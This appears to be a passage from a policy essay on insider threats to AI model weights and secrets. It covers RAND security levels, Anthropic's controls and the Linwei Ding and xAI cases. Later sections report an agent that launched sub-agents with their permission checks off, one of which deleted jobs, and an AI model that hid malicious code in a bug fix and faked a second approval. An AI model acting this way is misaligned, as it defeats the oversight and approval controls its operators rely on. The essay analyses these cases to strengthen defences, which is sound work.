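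Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know all of it. Thiergart thinks that the extreme version common in government would reduce AI developers' productivity too much. The NSA faced the same trade-off after 2001 and chose to share information, which helped Snowden. But a developer can tightly restrict access to the weights, which few people need to read, and let researchers talk fairly freely about their methods, if it accepts that some of the methods will leak.

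### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced five security levels for model weights, each describing the attackers a system should be able to stop. People now commonly use these levels to compare AI developers.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
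| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The best of those organisations, in most of their top-priority operations |

RAND worded the top level, SL5, cautiously. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop the operations it is meant to withstand, whereas SL3 and SL4 systems "can likely" stop theirs. RAND relied heavily on interviews with 32 experts, who sometimes disagreed. Only two specialised in insider threats, so the levels probably reflect more knowledge of hackers than of dishonest employees.

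RAND recommends protecting weights from insiders by keeping few copies, authorising few people to access them, requiring approval from more than one person, and restricting the interfaces through which staff use the model. The first two measures reduce the number of places and people a developer has to watch. The third applies the NSA's two-person control to model weights.

The fourth has no close equivalent in Snowden's case. A researcher who wants to test a model sends a request to the server that holds it. The server runs the model and sends back the answer or measurement, but it has no command for sending back the weights. RAND points out that most work with a model does not require free access to all of its weights. An NSA analyst has to open a report to use it, so the agency could never separate use from copying as fully.

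An incident at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows the value of this separation. In April 2026 the company learned from an outside tip that contractors at companies that labelled data for it had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. The lapse was serious, but the contractors did not get the weights. Anthropic ended their access to the model by closing the route, which would not have worked if they had copied the weights.

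RAND's newer levels for algorithmic secrets supplement its levels for weights. For example, a company can aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that a company could reach level 3 for secrets, which includes an insider threat program and separated networks, without becoming unrecognisable as a company. Levels 4 and 5 involve isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, and a company might need the government's help to reach them.

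Outsiders place most leading developers near the middle of the scale. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and warned that some were well below this. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at about SL3. Both estimates are informed guesses based partly on what companies choose to disclose. SL3 seems too high for Anthropic's protections against insiders, because the company says they do not cover the insiders with the most access.

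### What developers say they do

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to stop giving anyone permanent, high-privilege access to the weights, according to the log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). Employees would get temporary access after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. The company also planned to review all changes to the code that runs its systems, and to plant fake weights that would raise an alarm if someone accessed them. In May 2025, Anthropic named two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing data among its security measures.

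In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic listed ten controls. Those that matter most for insiders are:

- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive parts of the network
- a second employee's approval for access to weights
- a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts
- technical rules against writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's control
- rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved devices or network locations
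- separation of networks that differ in sensitivity

These are Anthropic's own descriptions, and the company redacted some of its explanation of the second approval. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's next report, notes that that report lists the same ten controls and redacts caveats on six, without revealing which six. Keeping such details from attackers is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether, for example, some administrators can skip the second approval.

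The controls are stronger together. At 10 megabits per second, a thief who had to log in again every hour would do so about 222 times before he had sent a terabyte. He might avoid this by starting the transfer under an automated account whose login does not expire. The storage rule stops him from copying the weights to his own account with the same cloud provider, which would bypass the limit at the network's edge. Rejecting requests from unapproved locations stops someone abroad who has stolen a password, but it would not have stopped Snowden, who worked in an NSA building.

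Anthropic's 2024 plan described separating projects through permissions for each role, which would also cover training techniques, so that an employee could work on one part of a model without seeing how colleagues had built the rest. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company has since tested something stricter, a prototype of how its work would run under extreme security, including on isolated networks. In May 2026 the company doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years, but by 19 October it planned to start running some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future".

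Anthropic learned more from the prototype about network security than about physical security. Its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier plans, shows that the project was supposed to include equally strong physical security. The company says it did not focus on that part because it prioritized other work.

Less is public about OpenAI, though *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites some evidence that it may be taking similar steps. OpenAI has also committed to adding security controls during development for any model that reaches, or seems likely to reach, the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework, even if it never releases the model. This is a good principle, since unreleased models can also be stolen. But the essay describes the details of the extra controls as vague or missing.

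### Who counts as an insider?

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its main security standard, called ASL-3, to exclude "sophisticated insiders". It defines these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, the standard would not cover an administrator in Snowden's position, even if his methods were simple.

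Anthropic called the change a minor revision. Its two-person rule and hourly logins may well stop some of these insiders, but the company does not claim that they would, and says a reliable defence would need more investment than it has made so far. This is more candid than the NSA's habit of reporting unfinished measures as complete. But the exclusion could also help outside attackers, because if a large share of the technical staff can request access, a hacker only has to take over one of their accounts.

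According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by February 2026 Anthropic was recommending that the whole industry meet the SL4 standard and protect itself against insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic presents this as what everyone should have to do, separate from what it will do alone.

The narrower standard also led to a dispute about cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in many of their data centres, and Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic. In November 2025 Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the company was probably breaking its own policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reasoned in steps:

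1. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams".
2. With a senior executive's support, such a team at a cloud provider could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude.
3. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a machine's memory.
4. Anthropic was therefore not protected against one of the groups on its list.

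Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in all cloud environments. He would not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 change dealt with the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also said the scenario was outside the policy. He understood "insiders" to include people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights, and doubted that there were thousands of them. He did not think executives at these companies were likely to approve a theft. Habryka had asked several people with some background in security, and said none of them read "insiders" as Karnofsky did.

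The two men then found they had been discussing different groups. Data centre staff may be able to walk up to a machine without having permission to read the weights on it. Karnofsky came to count these staff among the attackers the standard covers. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security. Habryka thought such protection unlikely.

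Habryka has the better argument about the wording. Few readers would expect "insider" to include a rival's executives, and Anthropic's February 2026 report still defines a "sophisticated insider" without defining an insider. But his scenario seems unlikely. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and even that seems high for a crime that could send executives to prison and drive away cloud customers.

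The technical question is more important, and nobody outside these companies can answer it. A thief with physical access to a machine will find the weights much harder to extract if the processor keeps them encrypted in memory. Habryka noted that most of the precautions in Anthropic's paper on this subject were not standard practice in data centres. In February 2026 Anthropic listed a study of using such hardware throughout its research as a possible project, but neither of the two projects it had under way by April was this study.

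US agencies that use someone else's classified network need a written agreement about monitoring. An AI developer needs at least as much from a cloud provider: a list of the people who can access the machines, records that the provider's staff cannot alter, and a right to inspect.

### Applying the NSA's experience

The NSA announced reductions in privileged access before it knew how many people had it. AI developers could easily do the same. Habryka guessed that a narrow reading of "sophisticated insider" would cover 50 to 100 people and a broad one 2,000 to 3,000. If reasonable readings differ this much, a promise to cut the number means little unless the developer defines who counts.

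A useful count would include everyone who can read the weights, give others access to them, or change software that can read them. The last group may be the largest and, as at the CIA, the easiest to overlook. Anthropic's plan to require a review of code changes is a sensible response, because it prevents a programmer from secretly giving himself access that the approval system would refuse.

A developer also needs to count copies of its model weights, because companies keep many versions of a model. Some have the safeguards removed for research, and a thief might prefer one of those. Anthropic's February report sorts its models into categories by use and risk but does not list each model.

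Limiting network speed slows remote theft but doesn't stop someone with physical access. At 10 megabits per second, copying a terabyte over the network takes nine days, but someone who can plug in a drive that writes a gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes. Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, which a person can carry out of the building. The NSA controlled the doors of its machine rooms fairly well but left server racks unlocked inside. Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres in October 2026, as it began building more of its own. That is the right time to do it, because locks and cameras cost less to plan from the start than to add later.

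Careless approval is probably a larger risk than conspiracy. A developer can measure it by having trusted staff send requests that a careful approver should refuse, such as one for a full copy of the weights to fix a display error. If approvers accept 9 of 60 such requests (invented figures), about 15 percent of bad requests get through. If they accept none of 50, the true rate could still be as high as 6 percent, so the company should keep testing. Approvers will also check more carefully if they know that some requests are tests.

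The developer should publish at least what kind of test it uses and how often it runs the test, and should decide in advance what counts as success. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but a company could meet a target like that while leaving the hardest items for last.

### AI agents and automated accounts

Computer networks have long had accounts for programs, such as one that makes nightly backups. These accounts often have broad access, and nobody notices when they are active at 3 a.m. AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, are a newer kind of user. An agent that repairs servers or manages training runs may need an administrator's privileges, but unlike a backup program, it chooses which commands to run.

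Thiergart argues that developers should treat these agents as a new type of insider. Anthropic uses similar language, and wants to use its internal records to detect worrying behaviour by "both human and AI" insiders. An agent that is not trying to steal anything can still be dangerous, because it can misunderstand its instructions or follow hostile ones that someone has hidden in a web page or file.

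The blogger's commentary on Anthropic's August report describes a case of this kind. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic discovered this through the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it had no record of what the agent did. It has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

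The agents in this case got their powers through leftover settings. A developer can prevent this by giving each agent only the access its task requires, ending that access when the task is done, and ensuring that no agent can give another more access than it has itself. Each agent also needs its own account, linked to a responsible person. If an agent uses an employee's login, the log is as misleading as it was when Snowden used a colleague's certificate.

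Agents can also undermine two-party approval. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. Their normal safeguards had been removed, and they were deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, models acted against real targets online. In the most serious case, according to the same commentary, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for a public software project, then used a second account it controlled to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in these tests.

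The conditions were artificial, and a public software project has weaker identity checks than a company's internal network. But the trick would work against any system that counts accounts instead of people. For access to weights, at least one approver should be a human who confirms the request with a physical key that software can't operate.

Using a second AI model as the approver is cheaper, but it may add less protection than it seems to. Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly approves 5 percent of bad requests (an invented figure). If their mistakes are independent, 0.25 percent of bad requests get past both, but if the reviewers are copies of one model that make the same mistakes, 5 percent do.

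Most maintenance does not require an agent to read weights. An agent can restart a failed job or clear a full disk through a tool that performs only that action, just as a researcher can test a model without being able to copy it. The few tasks that require the weights, such as moving them to a new data centre, are rare enough for people to approve each one.

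## Vetting, monitoring and outside audit at AI developers

The people who approve access to a model's weights are employees too, and an AI developer has fewer ways to decide whom to trust than the NSA does. It cannot grant security clearances. With an applicant's consent, it can order a credit report and search court records, but it cannot see the government's travel and immigration records, banks' reports of suspicious activity, or an intelligence agency's past security records on the applicant.

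Companies also get less help from the criminal law. It is a crime for a government employee to knowingly take classified documents home to keep, whatever he plans to do with them. An AI developer's files are rarely classified, so prosecutors normally have to treat them as trade secrets. They must prove that the information was valuable because it was secret, that the company took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the person meant to benefit someone other than its owner.

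A private company also has no equivalent of the NSA's inspector general, who reports to Congress. Its internal auditors report to its managers and board, who can usually keep the findings private.

The government could fill the first of these gaps. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving developers more access to official personnel vetting and to government penetration testers, who try to break into a network to find its weaknesses. Official vetting would give companies better information, though Snowden passed it twice. It could also give the government a say in who may work at a private company, which many AI researchers would probably dislike.

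### Limits on screening and monitoring

The NSA gives job applicants polygraph tests, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers in the United States to do the same. A company that has suffered a specific loss can ask an employee it reasonably suspects to take a test, but only under strict conditions. The restriction probably does AI developers little harm, since polygraphs can miss spies. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the names of informants, passed two while he was spying.

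American law also forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, so a developer worried about Chinese espionage cannot reject applicants because they come from China. Suspicion based on origin has a poor record anyway. The Wire China describes a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin under the Justice Department's "China Initiative", which the Biden administration ended in 2022 after criticism from rights groups. Unlike those prosecutors, an employer who quietly rejects an applicant does not have to present evidence in court. It is fairer and more useful to ask everyone with sensitive access the same questions, for example about second jobs and foreign business interests.

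European employers face tighter limits on monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose company dismissed him after reading personal messages he sent from a work account. It said the Romanian courts should have asked whether the company had warned him how closely it would monitor him, whether it had a good reason, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An AI developer with an office in London or Zurich can still log who opens the weights, but it would find it much harder to justify recording every employee's keystrokes, as US agencies must be able to do on classified networks.

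EU data protection law also lets a private employer handle records of criminal convictions only where EU or national law authorises it. However, the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) encourages background checks. Developers sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to set a security goal that covers insiders. They also agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, or to take other measures that achieve the same aim. Countries still differ in what they allow such a check to include.

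### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider case at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the chips, network cards and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large models, and the case did not involve model weights.

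While he was copying, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he told Google about neither company. Prosecutors also said he had an intern use his badge several times while he was in China, so that he would appear to be at the office.

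Ding would have been hard to catch with the alerts that agencies use to detect bulk copying. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files over roughly a year, an average of one or two a day. A ban on uploads to personal cloud accounts would have been more likely to stop him, provided it covered personal accounts on Google's own cloud service. Google could also have compared badge records with login locations, because a badge record, like a digital certificate, doesn't prove who used the credential.

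The case also shows how uncertain prosecution is. Ding's lawyer told the jury that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors and Google were trying to turn employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). But in January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would do so.

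Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August and upheld the others. He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding, while copying the material, knew or intended that China's government would benefit. Some of the strongest evidence of a link to the government was Ding's application to a Shanghai talent program in late 2023, in which he promised to help China match the world's computing power, but he had finished the uploads by then.

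On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and almost $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Mint puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

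Jareh Dalke worked at the NSA for less than four weeks, printed documents there and tried to sell them to Russia. He was sentenced to more than 21 years in prison. The two crimes were different, but the threat of prison probably deters insiders less at an AI developer than at an intelligence agency.

### The engineer who left xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, has accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of taking its secrets before resigning to join a competitor. No court has ruled on whether the company's account, summarized here, is true. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and had access to parts of all its technology. In the summer of 2025 he sold about $7 million of his xAI shares. On 25 July, the day he received the last of the money, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop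 to storage he controlled. He resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

The company alleges that Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, then deleted his browser history and system logs. It also says he admitted the copying in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate about returning company material. A company can enforce such a certificate in court, but signing one does not prevent a dishonest employee from keeping company material.

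The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files had been deleted. Judge Rita Lin allowed him to object to parts of the order on the ground that complying might incriminate him. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that he was also under criminal investigation. Prosecutors are not known to have charged him.

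OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that this helped xAI contain the alleged theft but weakened its separate lawsuit against OpenAI. Since Li never started work there, xAI could not plausibly argue that OpenAI had used what he took. xAI also accused a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code before he moved to OpenAI. Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described its former employees' conduct but not OpenAI's. She dismissed an amended version in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

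Even a stronger lawsuit might have failed later. Beck Reed Riden points out that it is hard to show that a stolen file influenced a finished model, because developers do not fully understand how their models work. In an earlier case about self-driving cars, a court accepted indirect evidence. A new company had demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after an executive left a rival, which an expert thought was too fast for independent work. AI developers release new abilities often, so a sudden improvement would be much weaker evidence.

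Government-style financial checks would probably not have flagged Li, since someone with $7 million is unlikely to have alarming debts. Selling shares is also a weak warning sign, since, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, about 600 current and former OpenAI staff reportedly sold shares in one offer in October 2025.

A better time to check is at resignation, when a company can review what every departing employee has recently copied. A review of the previous 90 days should have covered the uploads that xAI alleges, but it would have missed Ding's, which ended about eight months before he left Google. Reviewing two years of records would cover both, if the company keeps its logs that long and the employee cannot delete them.

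### What xAI says it does

Developers have published a good deal about how they protect their machines but less about how they check their staff. To win a trade secret case, a company has to show that it took reasonable care of its secrets, so xAI's complaint lists its precautions. The company says it does background checks on employees and contractors who may access its data, trains all employees in security, and tests those who handle sensitive data. It also says it has a dedicated information security team and encrypts company laptops.

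xAI also uses NIST 800-171, a federal standard written for organisations that hold the government's sensitive but unclassified information, as the baseline for its internal security. It says it complies with SOC 2 Type II, which means outside accountants examined whether the controls it chose had worked over a period of time.

These are respectable controls, but few would hinder an employee with legitimate access. Encrypting a laptop protects its files from a thief, but its usual user can still read and upload them. The list does not mention blocking uploads to personal storage or reviewing what departing employees have copied, although xAI says it has other practices too. An accountant could truthfully report that every control on such a list worked even though an engineer could still leave with the source code.

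The list also omits how many people monitor staff activity, how often they find something, and what they do next. A developer could publish such figures without helping a thief much. It could report how many people with access to weights it had screened, how many alerts its analysts had reviewed, and how many investigations had followed.

### Contractors and Claude Mythos Preview

Background checks are of limited use if another company chooses the workers. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), the group got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group then used information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find the model. Hackers had taken that information from Mercor, a company that helps train AI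 models.

Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. This is probably the lapse that Anthropic learned of from an outside tip, although the company could in principle have noticed unfamiliar people using one of its most restricted models.

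An AI developer can address this problem with contract terms that require background checks for named individuals, limit each of them to a separate account that can access only the assigned model, and give the developer the right to see the contractor's logs. The separate accounts matter most, because a background check would not reveal that someone belongs to a forum whose members like getting into new models early.

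### What outside checks would test

The Pentagon's auditors found the NSA's unlocked server racks by visiting its sites, not by reading its progress reports. An outside check on an AI developer is therefore much more useful if it tests the controls than if it relies on the developer's reports.

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to design options for AI. The table compares their four main approaches.

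| Approach | Developers it would cover | How outsiders would check | What happens if a developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | All those with high-risk models | Audits, inspections in person, government penetration tests, reports from whistleblowers | Penalties, up to a halt in operations |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | Those that want federal business | Vulnerability scans and periodic outside audits | Loss of the authorisation |
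| Certification by the industry | Those that join | Vulnerability scans and periodic outside audits | Loss of the certificate |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Those that take part | Government penetration tests, if the developer wants them | Nothing |

Only government-enforced standards would require developers to accept in-person inspections and government penetration tests. Under voluntary cooperation, the penetration tests would be optional. Enforced standards would also cost the industry the most, and Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could shut out small companies and slow innovation. They think the choice of approach should depend mainly on how dangerous one thinks advanced AI could become. Someone who thinks it could cause catastrophes has good reason to want enforced standards, while someone less worried may think certification is enough.

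A penetration test can also miss insiders, because testers often begin outside the network. Ding and Snowden were already inside. To test for someone like them, an auditor should begin with an ordinary employee's account and try to upload a harmless marked file to personal storage. The auditor should also check whether people who left last month can still log in, and should get the list of people with access from the computers themselves, because the company's own list may be incomplete.

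In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, and an auditor could apparently satisfy it by only reading policies and interviewing managers. It could become useful if the companies instruct their auditors to attempt thefts and publish a summary of the results.

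Illinois audits are due to start in 2028, and the auditors will face the same choice. An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own published policy may find full compliance even where the policy is weak. Anthropic's main security standard, for example, excludes the insiders with the most access. A company could pass an audit against such a standard and still be unable to stop one of its own administrators.

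Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them. OpenAI promised to do the same. They could learn things a visiting auditor would miss, such as whether staff routinely approve one another's requests without reading them. But people hired to evaluate models may know little about security, and a company would have to give them access to its logs and permission to test its defences. It should also restrict and monitor the evaluators, because they would be insiders too.

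Evaluators have a reason to soften bad news if the developer can dismiss them whenever it likes. A fixed term would help, as would a right to report serious findings to a regulator.

### Leaks and safety warnings

Mitch and colleagues propose using whistleblowers in a government-enforced regime to help check whether companies follow the rules. An employee may know long before an auditor arrives that a written control is not being applied. Monitoring that frightens employees into silence therefore weakens outside checks as well as the employees' own rights.

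Companies can fairly reply that an employee caught taking training code to a competitor may call himself a whistleblower, and that an employee with real concerns might release details that make a model easier to steal or misuse. Monitoring can also help an honest whistleblower by preserving evidence that a manager would like to delete. These are strong reasons to monitor access to weights, but much weaker reasons to search employees' messages for criticism of the company.

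Employees have some reason to fear retaliation. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former xAI engineer has sued the company in California, claiming that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in Grok. His claim is only an allegation, but other employees will read about it, and some may keep quiet even if xAI eventually wins.

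A California statute that took effect in January 2026 forbids large AI developers to punish employees for reporting a serious danger to public safety to the state's attorney general, the federal government or managers with authority to act. It also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, the protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A system administrator who discovers a problem might have to rely on older California law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law.

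Federal law also gives limited protection to people who disclose documents. A person can give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exception does not cover giving the secret to a journalist, and it may not cover reporting a danger that involves no violation of law. Under the EU's whistleblower rules, going public can also be lawful, for example when there is an imminent danger to the public.

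Many employees will not know about these exceptions. xAI says the agreement its staff sign covers any non-public information a competitor could use against the company. A failed safety test could easily fit that description. Companies should explain the exceptions in plain language alongside the rule, both in the contract and in training.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer discovers that her company has concealed a failed safety test, so she copies the results and sends them to the attorney general. The company's monitoring software would flag this as apparent theft, because she opened sensitive files that her job did not require and sent them outside the company. The analyst who receives the alert must investigate it, but the company can decide in advance which details each person involved will be told.

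The analyst should first establish which files left and whether they included weights, code or anything else that could help a thief. If they did, the company may need to suspend her access to those systems at once, which it can do without knowing her opinion of its safety record. If the files seem to concern a safety complaint, the analyst should stop reading and pass the case to a lawyer outside her chain of command, preferably at an outside firm. The managers she has complained about should not learn her name or take part in the decision.

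The reporting channel should also run on a system that the company's own administrators cannot read, because they could otherwise use the server logs to identify anonymous reporters. Someone outside the leak investigation should follow up the employee's safety complaint, even if the investigation finds that she broke a rule in reporting it, because the danger may still be real.

Some leaks start with an unanswered complaint. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff how stricter security would affect their work, and offering counselling and ethics advisers to people in security and safety teams. These measures could help with an employee who has lost faith in the company's leaders but has not yet decided what to do, though they would do little about someone like Ding, who wanted to start a company. The advisers would need to promise confidentiality and explain its limits at the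 start, since few people will confide in someone who might report them to the leak investigators.
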